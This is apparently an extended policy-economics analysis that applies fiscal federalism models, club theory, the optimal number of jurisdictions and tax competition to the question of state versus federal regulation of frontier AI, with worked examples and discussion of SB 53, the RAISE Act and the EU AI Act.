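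In 1972 Oates settled largely by definition whether central provision must be uniform. According to Breton's *An Introduction to Decentralization Failure*, Oates reasoned that a central government that reproduced every local decision would amount to a federal system, so he used "centralised" only for uniform provision. Breton finds this unconvincing because definitions seldom settle questions about how governments behave.

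Oates later offered reasons. In *An Essay on Fiscal Federalism* (1999), he argued that local governments are closer to the people and know things about local tastes and costs that a central agency probably does not. He restated this in 2002 and also described a political limit: even a well-informed central government faces "pervasive political pressures for equality of treatment", so it struggles to justify giving one area more than another. For example, a senator whose state received weaker protection against AI-assisted fraud would have trouble justifying it to voters on the grounds that they preferred less protection.

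The central government could ask each district what it wants, but the answers may be unreliable. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (Koethenbuerger, 2007) points to work by Peter Klibanoff and Michel Poitevin on why. If the central government uses the answers to decide who pays, a district that wants little of the good may misstate its preferences for fear of becoming a large net contributor. A central government that expects this may do best to treat all districts alike. The same problem arises within a single town when a household understates how much it values mosquito spraying.

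Breton counters with cases in which central governments do vary what they provide. Canada's federal government regulates fisheries differently on its Atlantic and Pacific coasts. French prefects adapt national policies to local conditions. The Canada Health Act sets minimum standards for provincial health programmes but lets the provinces differ in other respects. Feidler and Staal cite American examples from Besley and Coate, in which federal spending on highways, harbours and parks is unequal across states and districts.

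Breton also doubts that uniform provision, where it exists, proves people are getting something they did not want. Canada bars capital punishment everywhere, while American states differ on it. Canadians could have left the matter to the provinces but have not, perhaps because they prefer one rule.

These examples rule out strict uniformity. Oates's argument can still hold with the weaker claim that central governments fit local tastes less closely than local governments do. *Decentralization in the Public Sector*, an empirical study by Wallis and Oates, claims only that centralised decisions "typically" produce relatively uniform levels.

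Two reforms that Agrawal and colleagues describe support the weaker claim. Bolivia increased its grants to local governments and gave them more control over the projects they funded. Afterwards, investment matched local needs more closely. Norway relaxed its rules on how local governments divided their grants between services, and spending then began to follow local demand. So central control had left local wants unmet in both countries. Neither reform concerned regulation, and Bolivia's changed the amount of money as well as who controlled it.

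If the centre can partly adapt policy to each district, centralisation becomes the better choice at a lower level of spillover. In the worked example, a centre that can get halfway from the uniform level to each district's ideal does better than local choice once κ exceeds about 0.13, instead of 0.20. Besley and Coate went further and had elected legislators choose the levels, which introduces political failures that a well-meaning planner would not have.

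### When larger spillovers favour local choice

Koethenbuerger showed that larger spillovers do not always strengthen the case for the centre, although the table might suggest that they do. In his model, each region benefits from its own spending plus a fraction α of its neighbour's, so the benefit to neighbours comes on top of the benefit at home. In Besley and Coate's model, a larger κ instead shifts weight from home to the neighbour.

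The result depends on how quickly the value of extra protection falls. If it falls more slowly than the logarithm implies, people with strong tastes want a great deal of protection, and local choice can produce more in total than a uniform centre would. With tastes of 1 and 3 again, and benefits that grow with the square root of protection, the regions choose levels of 1 and 9 when α is zero, a total of 10. The uniform centre provides 4 in each, a total of 8.

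When α rises to 0.1, a tenth of each region's spending also helps its neighbour. Total surplus rises from 10 to 10.91 under local choice and from 8 to 8.80 under the centre. The lead of local choice grows from 2.00 to 2.11, even though each region still ignores its neighbour when it decides, because regions spend more under local choice than under the centre and so more benefit spills over.

Koethenbuerger also proved that this happens only while local choice is already the better option. Once spillovers are large enough to make central control better, increasing them further never makes local choice better again. The effect does not arise with logarithmic benefits, so the worked example is unaffected. The general rule that small spillovers favour local choice and large ones favour the centre still holds. But evidence that some harm from AI crosses state lines does not justify consolidation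 unless the spillover is large enough to outweigh the loss of local fit.

### One AI model for every state

Oates traced uniform provision to politics and poor information, but for some goods it comes from the nature of the good. Breton observes that a country can hardly provide national defence or an exchange-rate policy in different amounts to different regions. Koethenbuerger left pure public goods out of his model because their uniformity would come from the goods themselves and could not count as a failing of central government.

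Much of frontier AI safety resembles defence in this respect. A developer trains a model once and sells it in every state. If it guards the model against theft, tests it for dangerous abilities before release, or halts a training run that is going wrong, it protects everyone at once. Guarding Ohio's copy of the model well would not help if Indiana's were badly guarded, because a thief could steal the same model from Indiana.

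For these tasks, local choice loses the advantage that Oates claimed for it. People in district 1 may still want less strictness than people in district 2, so any single level will disappoint some of them. But the districts could not each have their own level even if the decision were left to them. Since some people will be disappointed under every arrangement, their disappointment is no reason to prefer one. The remaining question is who sets the common level. Without a central rule, it may be whichever large state has the strictest rule.

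Other AI rules can differ from place to place. A developer can switch off a feature for users in one state, show them a warning or check their age. States can also regulate the people who use AI, as Colorado has chosen to do, so an employer in Denver can follow a different rule from one in Dallas. Oates's trade-off applies to these rules in its original form. Deadlines for incident reports can also vary, as they do between California and New York, but this improves local fit less because the model behind the incident is the same in both states.

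Between these two groups, variation is possible but expensive. A developer could train and test a separate version of its model for a state with unusual demands. That would violate the theorem's second condition, that a given level of protection costs the same under local and central provision. The second version adds costs that a common rule would avoid, which count against local choice even when κ is zero.

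The two-district model also assumes that each district pays for its own rules. That is doubtful for AI, because a developer that complies with California's law may recover the cost from customers in every state. California would then ignore some of the costs of its rules as well as some of the benefits. If κ is again 0.2 and a fifth of each district's costs fall on the other, the two omissions cancel in each district's calculation, and the districts choose 1 and 3, as they would with no spillovers. Total strictness is then ideal, but the ideal levels for the two districts are 1.4 and 2.6, so district 1's rules are too weak and district 2's are too strict.

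## How many jurisdictions there should be

Oates compared local and central government in a country whose districts were already drawn. Other economists have asked how many governments there should be. Every government has to pay for some things whatever its population, such as a legislature, a court or a laboratory for testing AI models, so a few large governments are cheaper than many small ones. But as a government takes in more people, its policy moves further from what some of them want. The best number of governments balances the savings from having fewer of them against this mismatch between policy and what people want.

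### Sharing a swimming pool

In *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), James Buchanan wanted a theory for goods that people share with some others but not with all. These goods fall between a sandwich, which suits one person, and national defence, which covers everyone. Swimming pools were one example: Buchanan observed that rich communities had private pools while poorer ones shared theirs.

Suppose a pool costs $12,000 a year to run, and each member loses $30 a year in enjoyment for every other member who uses it. With 10 members, each pays $1,200 and loses $270 to crowding, a total of $1,470. The best size for the club is 20 members, where the total is lowest, at $1,170. With 40 members it is back to $1,470, because the extra crowding cancels the savings from lower fees.

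A pool twice as big might cost $20,000 and halve the crowding. It would work best with about 37 members, at a total of roughly $1,080 each, so the members of the smaller club would do better to build the larger pool and recruit more people. The best membership and the best pool size depend on each other. Essential Scholars (2023), an introduction to Buchanan's work, explains that he solved for both at once.

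Tiebout's towns also had a best size, but residents had to take a town's whole package of services. With clubs, a person can join one for swimming and another for tennis, and each can be a different size. *Retrospectives*, an article on the history of club theory, traces the theory to Buchanan's wish that people could pay exactly what they wanted for each public service.

Clubs work only if they can keep out people who don't pay. Part of AI oversight meets that condition. If a laboratory writes a confidential report on a model's dangerous abilities, it can share the report with the states that fund it and withhold it from the rest. Fifty states can read the report as easily as one, so there is no crowding and the best club is the largest possible one. But if the developer then fixes the model, people in states that paid nothing are safer too.

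### Distance and fixed cost

Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore turned the trade-off into a formula in *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997). They imagined people spread evenly along a line of length 1, where a person's position stands for both where they live and what they want from government, so neighbours have similar preferences. For AI, one end could stand for very light rules and the other for very strict ones.

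The cost of having N jurisdictions of equal size follows in four steps:

1. Each jurisdiction covers 1/N of the line and sets its policy at its own midpoint.
2. Its residents live between 0 and 1/(2N) from that midpoint, so their average distance is 1/(4N).
3. Each unit of distance costs a person h, which makes the average cost of distance h/(4N).
4. Each government has a fixed cost F, so together the governments cost F·N.

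The total cost is therefore

h/(4N) + F·N

One more jurisdiction lowers the first term by about h/(4N²) and raises the second by F. The two changes balance at

N* = ½√(h/F)

Radax (2009), in *The number and size of nations revisited*, gives the same result in the original notation, where h is the value of government services multiplied by the rate at which distance erodes it. If h is 100 and F is 1, the best number is five:

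| Jurisdictions | Cost of distance | Cost of governments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 1 | 26.0 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 10.0 |
| 7 | 3.6 | 7 | 10.6 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 50 | 50.5 |

In this model, having twice or half the best number of jurisdictions raises the total by only 25%, but having ten times the best number raises it fivefold. Because the formula uses a square root, a large change in costs is needed to change the best number much. With h still at 100, the best number is fifty if F is 0.01 and one if F is 25.

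### Why voters may divide too far

Voters might not choose the best number. In a single country where h is 6 and F is 1, everyone pays a tax of 1 and the average loss from distance is 1.5, for a total of 2.5. If the country splits in half, each half has to pay for a whole government, so the tax doubles to 2. The average loss from distance falls to 0.75, and the total rises to 2.75.

The split is wasteful, but about 58% of people would vote for it. People in the outer quarter at each end of the line get a government 0.25 closer, which is worth 1.5 to them, and pay an extra 1 in tax. Some people slightly further in also gain. People at the old centre lose 2.5 each because their tax rises and the policy moves away from them.

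Alesina and Spolaore found that when majorities can split and merge countries in this way, the number of countries settles at about √(h/2F), which is 41% above the best number for any h and F. In the example with h at 100, there are about seven countries instead of five, which raises the total cost by 6%.

In principle, people at the centre of a country could pay those at the edges to stay in it. Spolaore (2012) finds in *The Economics of Political Borders* that such payments are rare. Officials can't easily measure how much someone dislikes a policy, and the central government can stop paying once a region has joined. A state that gave up its AI law in return for a strict federal standard would take a similar risk, since a later Congress could weaken the standard.

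The claim that voting produces too many governments depends heavily on its assumptions. Radax dropped the assumption that people are spread evenly, and in most of the uneven distributions he tried, the result became ambiguous or reversed. In one of his examples three countries would be best, but only two form, because people near the border of a crowded country join it for its lower taxes. David Friedman, reviewing Alesina and Spolaore's later book for the Independent Institute, pointed out that the result also reverses if the loss from distance rises steeply enough, because a small minority at the edge then suffers badly but lacks the votes to leave. Etro (2003), in *Globalization and Political Geography*, let governments choose how much to spend and found that there could be too many or too few governments. In support of the claim, Spolaore cites a study of Japan that found more municipalities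 than would be efficient.

Nobody proposes to redraw American state borders for AI, and Congress can change only how many states write rules for developers. The formula for the best number of jurisdictions is therefore more relevant here than the result about voting. State legislators have their own biases, because they can overlook both costs and benefits to other states.

### What a competent regulator costs

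For AI oversight, F is the cost of running another regulator plus what developers spend to comply with another set of rules.

The resources an agency needs vary widely with its job. California's emergency services office can receive incident reports with a few trained staff and a secure mailbox. Testing whether an unreleased model can help someone build a weapon takes specialists in AI, biology and computer security, a great deal of computing power, and developers willing to grant access. Each additional agency with that access also gives someone another place to steal the model or its secrets.

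Suppose, for illustration, that a competent testing laboratory costs $50 million a year. A single national laboratory would cost each American about 15 cents. If every state had its own, the cost would be about $1.25 per person in California and $85 in Wyoming. All fifty together would cost $2.5 billion, or roughly $7 per American. A rich country could afford that, but the fifty laboratories would be duplicating the same tests.

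Skilled people may be harder to find than money. If the country had 300 people able to do this work and a good team needed 60, it could staff five laboratories. A sixth would have to take its staff from the others or from the developers. Evaluators would then be a fixed resource, like the 600 yards of beach in Tiebout's example, at least until universities and companies had trained more of them. Shani and Reingewertz, in *On the optimal allocation of responsibilities among national and subnational governments*, review a related idea called the zoo effect, in which some services need more resources than a small government has. A village of 500 people, for example, has no zoo at all rather than one-hundredth of a city's zoo.

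Even the federal government has struggled to keep its own AI testing body stable. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates advanced models. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to establish the center in law and authorise its funding. A month later, the center's director resigned after three months in the job. The head of its parent agency would run it for the time being, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). One resignation is weak evidence of a talent shortage, but a state building its own testing body would have to recruit from the same small pool with a smaller budget.

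Alesina and Spolaore's wider evidence that large governments are cheaper doesn't settle how many jurisdictions should regulate AI. Spolaore notes that government spending takes a smaller share of the economy in more populous countries. Friedman objected that Alesina and Spolaore's book found no significant saving in defence, where size should help most, but did find one in schooling, where size should help less because even a small country has many schools. Large, diverse countries might also spend less because their people agree on fewer things to fund. The argument for a single testing laboratory is stronger, because fifty laboratories testing the same model would mostly repeat each other's work.

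A state can also write rules without doing its own testing. It could require developers to publish the results of a federal test, or accept an audit that another state has accepted. Sharing tests and audits lowers the regulator's part of F and leaves the state free to decide what to do about the results.

### What another rulebook costs

Opponents of state AI laws have taken their main figure for compliance costs from privacy law. In *Federal Preemption and AI Regulation*, Stout (2025) argued for the House moratorium by citing a projection that inconsistent state privacy laws would cost $98–112 billion a year. ICLE, the research centre where Stout works, repeats the figure in its briefing *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium*.

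It comes from ITIF's *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*. ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a think tank that wants Congress to preempt such laws. It reached the estimate as follows:

1. It counted the privacy restrictions that each state passed from 2003 to 2021, out of a list of 15. It added other states' restrictions, giving more weight to states with large consumer and advertising industries.
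2. It scaled these scores up for industries that spend more on software per worker.
3. It compared the scores with industry profits and found that one more restriction went with profits 0.39% lower.
4. It applied that percentage to a future in which 32 states have a privacy law after five years and all 50 have one after fifteen.

California's 2018 privacy act, for example, counts as ten restrictions. At 0.39% of the state's $1.19 trillion in private-sector profits per restriction, the estimated cost is about $46 billion a year. ITIF put the cost to businesses in other states at another $32 billion. The projected national cost is $209–239 billion, of which $98–112 billion would fall on businesses outside the state that passed each law.

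That range understates the uncertainty of the estimate. The lower figure is for year five and the upper one for year fifteen, so the gap between them reflects only the difference in the number of laws. ITIF's own margin of error on the 0.39% would widen the range to roughly $40–180 billion. The comparison adjusts for the size of each state's economy but not for other lasting differences between states, which could explain some of the gap in profits.

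The $98–112 billion that Stout describes as "additional compliance costs" also includes sales and productivity that firms lose because they can use less data. These losses can be much larger than the cost of paperwork. ITIF (2022) estimated that a strict federal privacy law would cost $122 billion a year, a figure ITIF had already published in *The Costs of an Unnecessarily Stringent Federal Data Privacy Law* (2019). Such losses would make up $106 billion of that total. A narrower federal law would cost $6 billion. By ITIF's estimates, replacing a strict law with a narrow one would save about as much as sparing businesses the laws of other states.

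The method also doesn't measure how much the laws conflict. It counts restrictions, so a state that copies its neighbour's law adds as much to the total as one that contradicts it. Copying is common. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, which also wants a federal law, Crenshaw (2026) counted 20 states with comprehensive privacy laws and noted that most had followed Virginia's model.

ITIF's estimate for privacy laws does not apply well to laws on frontier developers. Privacy laws affect shops, insurers, banks and advertisers, and ITIF estimated that small businesses would bear $20–23 billion of the out-of-state cost. California's frontier law applies only to companies that train the very largest models. If all fifty states had such a law and ten companies were covered, each law would have to cost each company about $200 million a year for the cost outside the companies' home states to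 reach $98 billion. A safety framework and a set of incident reports cost far less than that, especially when the company has already written them for California.

Stout's analogy fits laws that govern the use of AI better, and the moratorium also targeted these. An act like Colorado's original one would have applied to many employers and lenders, including some with no compliance staff. A second or third set of rules could be a significant burden for them, as it is with privacy.

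He also argues that compliance costs are largely fixed and multiply as a company enters more states, and that a national company has to meet the strictest requirement in force. But if one strict standard satisfies every state, the company pays for it only once. The costs do multiply if states require different things, such as audits that follow incompatible methods, and they would be far higher if two states demanded incompatible changes to the model itself. The number of state laws is therefore a poor measure of F, which depends on how many of their requirements a developer cannot meet with work it has already done.

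### A different number for each task

The formula gives one number because Alesina and Spolaore's governments each provide a single bundle of services. If AI oversight is divided into tasks, each task has its own h and F. Testing a frontier model has a high F, and a second laboratory would not bring policy closer to what anyone wants, because everyone uses the same model. The best number of jurisdictions for testing is therefore one. Rules on chatbots in classrooms have a low F, and parents in different places disagree about them, so the best number could be in the hundreds.

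Mancur Olson generalized this idea in 1969 with his principle of fiscal equivalence, which holds that the people who benefit from a public good should be the ones who decide on it and pay for it. Since different goods reach different groups, each may need a government with its own boundaries. Oates's perfect correspondence is nearly the same ideal, but Olson gave particular attention to governments that are too large for the task.

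A flood wall that costs $1,000 and is worth $200 to each of ten riverside households is worth twice its cost. If a town of 100 households splits the bill equally, each pays $10, and the 90 households on higher ground have reason to vote against the wall. A district made up of only the ten riverside households would build it. Similarly, a national regulator might neglect AI systems that run casino games, which matter a lot to Nevada and little to most other states.

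In the 1990s the Swiss economists Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger proposed governments that each do one job, such as running schools or treating sewage, and have their own elected leaders and power to tax. Their territories overlap, so a household belongs to several at once. Towns, and in some cases individuals, can leave one provider and join another. Switzerland has long had separate school communes, and many Americans already live in a school district and a water district whose borders don't match those of their town. Under the proposal, citizens choose their governments, whereas in some industries the regulated firms have chosen their own regulator.

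Several states could fund one AI testing laboratory while each kept its own rules on AI in hiring or schools. A different group could run a shared office for incident reports. Shani and Reingewertz show why such groupings can make sense. Most models of federalism have only two levels, but theirs adds a region between the town and the nation. They find that the region can be the best provider when a service is too large for a town and tastes differ too much for one national policy. Many countries assign hospitals and waste treatment, for example, to that middle level.

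Single-purpose governments also have drawbacks. Each one needs its own managers, accounts and elections, which adds to F, and voters have more officials to watch. Their tasks can also depend on one another. The people who write safety standards need to know what the testers have found, and the officials who punish violations need to understand both. Splitting these jobs among three bodies saves money only if the bodies share what they know.

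The freedom to leave causes a further difficulty when benefits cross borders. A state that quits a shared sewage plant has to treat its own waste, but one that quits a shared testing laboratory saves its contribution while its residents still use models the laboratory has made safer. If enough states leave for this reason, the laboratory closes, even though every state would rather pay its share than do without it. Voluntary groups are therefore better suited to providing services they can deny to outsiders, such as confidential test reports or expert advice, than to making the models themselves safer.

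## Whether AI developers can leave a jurisdiction's rules

Tiebout assumed that people could leave a town if they disliked its taxes and services. A state that passes an AI law could lose the residents the law protects, the developers it regulates, or both.

Residents have little reason to move to another state for its AI laws. Few Americans move mainly for public services, and a law on frontier AI affects daily life less than a school does. Moving would also achieve almost nothing, because a developer that fixes a model for Californians also fixes it for Ohioans. Someone who left Ohio for California to get the protection of SB 53 would find the same models there. Where people move therefore doesn't show how much safety they want from frontier developers.

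Developers can move more easily, but whether moving frees them from a rule depends on the kind of rule. A location-based rule applies to a firm only because its offices, staff or data centres are in the jurisdiction. If a state taxes servers, a company can avoid the tax by building its data centre across the border. A market-access rule applies to any firm that sells or offers its product in the jurisdiction, wherever the firm is based. If California limits the lead in toys, a toymaker that moves from Los Angeles to Reno must still meet the limit on every toy it sells in California, and can avoid it only by no longer selling there.

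### What the statutes say

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act is a market-access rule. *Article 2* covers companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". It also covers AI systems run from abroad if people use their output in the EU. A developer that closed all its European offices would therefore owe the same duties if it still served the EU market.

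New York's law combines the two types. The final text of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers a frontier model only if someone develops, deploys or operates it at least partly in the state. Deploying a model means making it available for someone else to use, so a company in Austin falls under the act once New Yorkers can use its model. The act provides for such companies by requiring each large developer to file a statement that lists its principal place of business separately from any offices in New York. Each large developer must also pay a share of the regulator's running costs. A company that operates in the state without filing risks a penalty of $1,000 a day.

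The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the computing threshold. The definition doesn't mention location, so read literally it includes a laboratory in Paris with no Californian customers. The law firm Cooley's comparison of the California and New York acts, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), notes that California courts generally presume that state law does not apply outside the state. A court would therefore probably look for a link to California, such as sales there.

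SB 53's whistleblower protections are closer to a location-based rule. They cover employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and employment law usually depends on where the employee works. If a company moved its safety team from San Francisco to Seattle, those employees might lose SB 53's protection. New York's RAISE Act would not protect them, because the legislature removed the act's whistleblower section in the final amendments.

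| Law | What brings a developer under it | Is moving offices and data centres enough to escape? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the EU market | No |
| RAISE Act | Developing, deploying or operating a model at least partly in New York | No, if New Yorkers can still use the model |
| SB 53: publishing and reporting | Training a frontier model, with no place named | Probably not, if Californians can still use the model |
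| SB 53: whistleblowers | Employing staff who manage these risks, with no place named | Possibly |

Market-access rules are weakest before a model is released. Article 2 of the EU act excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. RAISE applies model by model, so it does not cover a model that a company trains in Texas and uses only inside its Texas offices. SB 53's wording would cover that model, but the presumption that California law does not apply outside the state makes this uncertain. A developer's location therefore still matters before release, when a model can already be stolen or cause harm inside the company that built it.

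### How one market's rule becomes everyone's

In 1995 the political scientist David Vogel described the "California effect". California had set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country. Carmakers wanted to sell there, other states adopted the limits, and national standards moved towards them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford later described a similar "Brussels effect", in which companies apply EU rules worldwide.

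In Bradford's account, a jurisdiction needs a large market, a capable regulator and a willingness to set strict rules. The rules must also apply to something that is unlikely to move elsewhere, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, companies must find it impractical to make a separate product for the strict market.

A developer complies with a state's rule in whichever way costs least, and withdraws from the state if even that would cost more than the profit it earns there. Suppose a state requires a safety test that costs $20 million a year if the developer tests one model for the whole country. Running two versions, one tested and one untested, would cost $35 million. The developer tests the single model, and people in every state benefit. If the state instead demands a change that customers elsewhere dislike, and making it everywhere would cost $60 million in lost sales, the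 developer runs two versions.

The frontier laws tend to affect what developers do outside the states that passed them. People in any state can read a safety framework on a company's website, and both state acts allow a transparency report to be part of a model's ordinary documentation. Anthropic, for example, published a framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53, and it covers the same models that the company sells elsewhere. Cooley considers it feasible to use a single compliance approach for both states. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* quotes Danny Tobey, a partner at the law firm DLA Piper, who says the two laws may become "a de facto federal standard".

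Rules also spread when legislatures copy one another. Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York then copied SB 53's definition of a frontier model almost word for word.

New York weakened its law by copying California's. The original RAISE Act required an annual independent audit and prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed both and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. If the audit requirement had survived, developers would probably have had to audit the same models they sell in every other state. As a large state that acted first, California did more to set the common standard than New York, which had the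 strictest bill.

A developer's single nationwide policy can also be stricter than any one state's law. To comply with both the California and New York acts, a developer must report most incidents within New York's 72-hour deadline and give its safety staff the anonymous channel for raising concerns that California requires. RAISE also allows New York's financial regulator to consider further reporting and publication requirements without a new statute, so one state agency could add to what developers do nationwide.

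### Products that Europeans did not get

The Brussels effect fails when a company can withhold a product from Europeans. On 8 June 2026 Apple said that EU regulators had rejected all its proposals for bringing Siri AI to iPhones and iPads under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology platforms. Apple gave no date for a European release (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). Users in China would also have to wait (Chen, 2026, *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*). Apple and the EU blamed each other for the European delay (ABC News, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*).

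Apple had announced an earlier delay in June 2024, when it said it would hold back its first set of AI features from the EU, again citing the Digital Markets Act. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after American ones. Meta paused the European launch of its AI assistant in June 2024 after objections from Ireland's privacy regulator, then released a text-only version in March 2025. Its licence for the Llama 4 models, published in April 2025, withheld some rights from companies based in the EU but let Europeans use products that other firms built with the models.

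These disputes mostly concerned competition and privacy law. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) also points to privacy rules as a cause of delay. The cases show that developers do treat Europe separately, but they are weak evidence that safety rules would have the same effect. A competition rule can require Apple to open its phones to rivals, which Apple has commercial reasons to resist everywhere. Several developers already do the kind of testing for dangerous abilities that a safety rule might require.

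Withholding a product also changes who bears the burden of a strict rule. Customers elsewhere share the burden if a company applies the rule everywhere, but if it withholds the product, the people who lose access live where the rule was made and can complain to the officials who made it. A strict jurisdiction therefore has a reason to consider whether its rule's benefits justify the burden when companies can treat that jurisdiction separately.

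### When the strictest rule binds everyone

In the two-district example, people in district 1 still have a taste of 1 for AI safety rules and people in district 2 have a taste of 3. If developers sell one model everywhere and follow the strictest law, district 2's rule sets the level in both districts. A level of g is worth 3 ln g to each person in district 2 and costs them g, so the district chooses g = 3, where the marginal benefit, 3/g, equals the marginal cost, 1. Spillovers no longer give district 2 a reason to choose a weaker rule, because its rule also applies in district 1.

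Total surplus is then

(1 + 3) ln 3 − (2 × 3) = −1.61

It is the same at every κ because both districts have the same level. The table gives each district's share, and the totals differ slightly because of rounding.

| Arrangement | District 1 | District 2 | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate levels, κ = 0.2 | −0.80 | −0.43 | −1.24 |
| Separate levels, κ = 0.5 | −0.64 | −1.93 | −2.58 |
| District 2's level of 3 in both, any κ | −1.90 | 0.30 | −1.61 |
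| Uniform centre's level of 2 in both, any κ | −1.31 | 0.08 | −1.23 |

The strictest rule is always worse than the uniform centre, and it is better than separate local levels only when κ is above about 0.30. District 2 sets too strict a rule because it ignores the costs to district 1. At a level of 3, a little more strictness benefits people in district 2 by exactly as much as it costs them, while people in district 1 bear the same cost for a third of the benefit.

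The loss is much smaller when tastes are closer. With tastes of 1.5 and 2.5, total surplus is −1.33 under the strictest rule and −1.23 under the centre, and the strictest rule yields more surplus than separate levels once κ passes about 0.22. Current frontier laws may resemble this milder case, since they mostly require developers to publish and report. But New York also charges its regulator's costs to developers, who may pass them on to customers in other states, so New York has less reason to keep those costs down.

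This is the problem behind Stout's complaint that a national company must meet the strictest law in force. He adds that the strictest requirements of different states may make little sense together. He calls the outcome a "race to the bottom", though economists usually use that phrase to describe governments weakening their rules to attract business.

Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, made the political version of the argument to a House subcommittee: "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation." Thierer works for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, and wants Congress to preempt state rules on frontier models and have federal testers oversee those models instead. People in Ohio cannot vote out California's legislators, so his objection has force whether or not one accepts his remedy.

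Supporters of the state laws can reply that the laws give Ohioans protection that Congress has not provided. In the example, a level of 3 in both districts produces more total surplus than any single central level below about 1.25. Whether preemption helps therefore depends on what Congress would enact in place of the state laws.

The state laws also allow for a federal one. Both let a developer meet its incident-reporting duties by following federal rules that are at least as strict, once the state has approved those rules. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also bars California's cities and counties from making rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so the legislature evidently accepts the case against a patchwork within the state.

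### When courts strike down a state's rule

Even without an act of Congress, a court can strike down a state law that burdens trade between states too heavily. Courts infer this limit, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, from Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that RAISE's explicit link to New York could help it survive a challenge on these grounds. SB 53 has no similar provision tying it to California.

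The Supreme Court has been fairly tolerant of market-access rules. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

Frazier (2026), in *The Obstruction Doctrine*, proposes a stricter test for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A state law would fail if it did any of the following:

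- blocked access to a national market
- took over a subject that needs a single national rule
- interfered with a national effort already under way

Frazier builds the test from older cases about trade and transport. In one, Arizona had limited trains to 14 passenger cars or 70 freight cars. A railway crossing the state had to run short trains for much of the journey or break up long ones near the border. The Supreme Court struck down the limit in 1945 and later rejected limits on truck length in Wisconsin and Iowa.

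SB 53 is not much like Arizona's limit on train length. Publishing a framework in California does not change what a developer can offer in Texas, whereas Arizona's limit also shortened trains in New Mexico. A state law telling developers how to train their models would be much more like the Arizona limit. The third part of the test is harder to apply because it is unclear how formal a national effort must be. If a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies counted, the test could threaten almost any state law on frontier AI. Frazier acknowledges that no single source endorses the test as a formal doctrine and presents it as the start of a research project.

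### Competing for offices and data centres

Location-based rules tend to pull governments towards weaker rules and lower taxes. The theory of tax competition, which the economists George Zodrow and Peter Mieszkowski helped to found in 1986, explains why. In the standard model, towns pay for services by taxing capital, such as machinery, which can move between towns but is fixed in total across the country.

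Suppose a town has 100 racks of servers and taxes each at $10. If it raises the tax to $11, owners move five racks elsewhere, so revenue rises from $1,000 to $1,045. Total local wages fall by nearly $100, because the owners can earn the same return in other towns and the cost of the tax falls on workers who stay. The increase is worthwhile only if residents value the extra services at more than twice what they cost. The five racks raise wages and revenue in other towns, but the first town's government ignores that gain. Every town does the same, so all of them tax and spend too little. A single national rate would solve the problem, because owners could not lower their tax by moving racks to another town.

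Brueckner (2004), in *Fiscal Decentralization with Distortionary Taxation*, compared this loss with the gain from Tiebout sorting. He simulated an economy with two groups of people, one wanting more public services than the other. In the decentralised version, each group had its own community and paid for services with a tax on capital. In the centralised version, everyone had the same services and tax.

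Local choice was better when the groups' tastes differed widely and capital was slow to leave. When capital left readily, local choice was worse no matter how much tastes differed. Capital also concentrated in the communities that wanted fewer services and therefore taxed less. Larger communities that considered their effect on the whole capital market were less reluctant to tax capital, which favoured local choice. By the same logic, California risks less by taxing capital than a small town does, though it can still lose a data centre to Nevada.

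Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab showed in 1988 that competition for capital need not lead to bad policy. In their model, many small communities set both a tax on capital and a limit on pollution. Looser limits attract capital and raise wages but make the air dirtier. If the same residents get the wages and breathe the air, they weigh the two correctly, so they choose the efficient limit and do not tax capital.

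That result holds only under demanding conditions:

- Each community is too small to affect the return on capital elsewhere.
- Its pollution stays within its borders.
- It can raise money without taxing capital. Otherwise it loosens its limits to attract more capital to tax.
- Its officials do what residents want instead of seeking larger budgets.
- Its residents agree. If they are divided between workers and people who live on other income, the majority may choose limits that are too loose or too strict.

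These conditions fit the local effects of a data centre better than the risks from a model trained there. Noise and water use are mostly local, so a county that decides how much to tolerate in exchange for jobs may choose well. The model's risks fall almost entirely on people elsewhere. A county that relaxed safety rules to attract the training run would get the jobs and escape nearly all the harm, which is the situation Oates and Schwab had to exclude.

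The effect of tax breaks suggests that data centres are unusually mobile before they are built. Most American states offer data centres these breaks. Virginia exempts them from sales tax on equipment, and in 2019 the legislature's audit commission estimated that 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption would not have come without it. By contrast, the economist Timothy Bartik concluded in 2018 that typical business incentives change between 2% and 25% of the location decisions they are meant to influence. A data centre needs land, power and a fast connection, which many states can supply, and it can serve customers far away.

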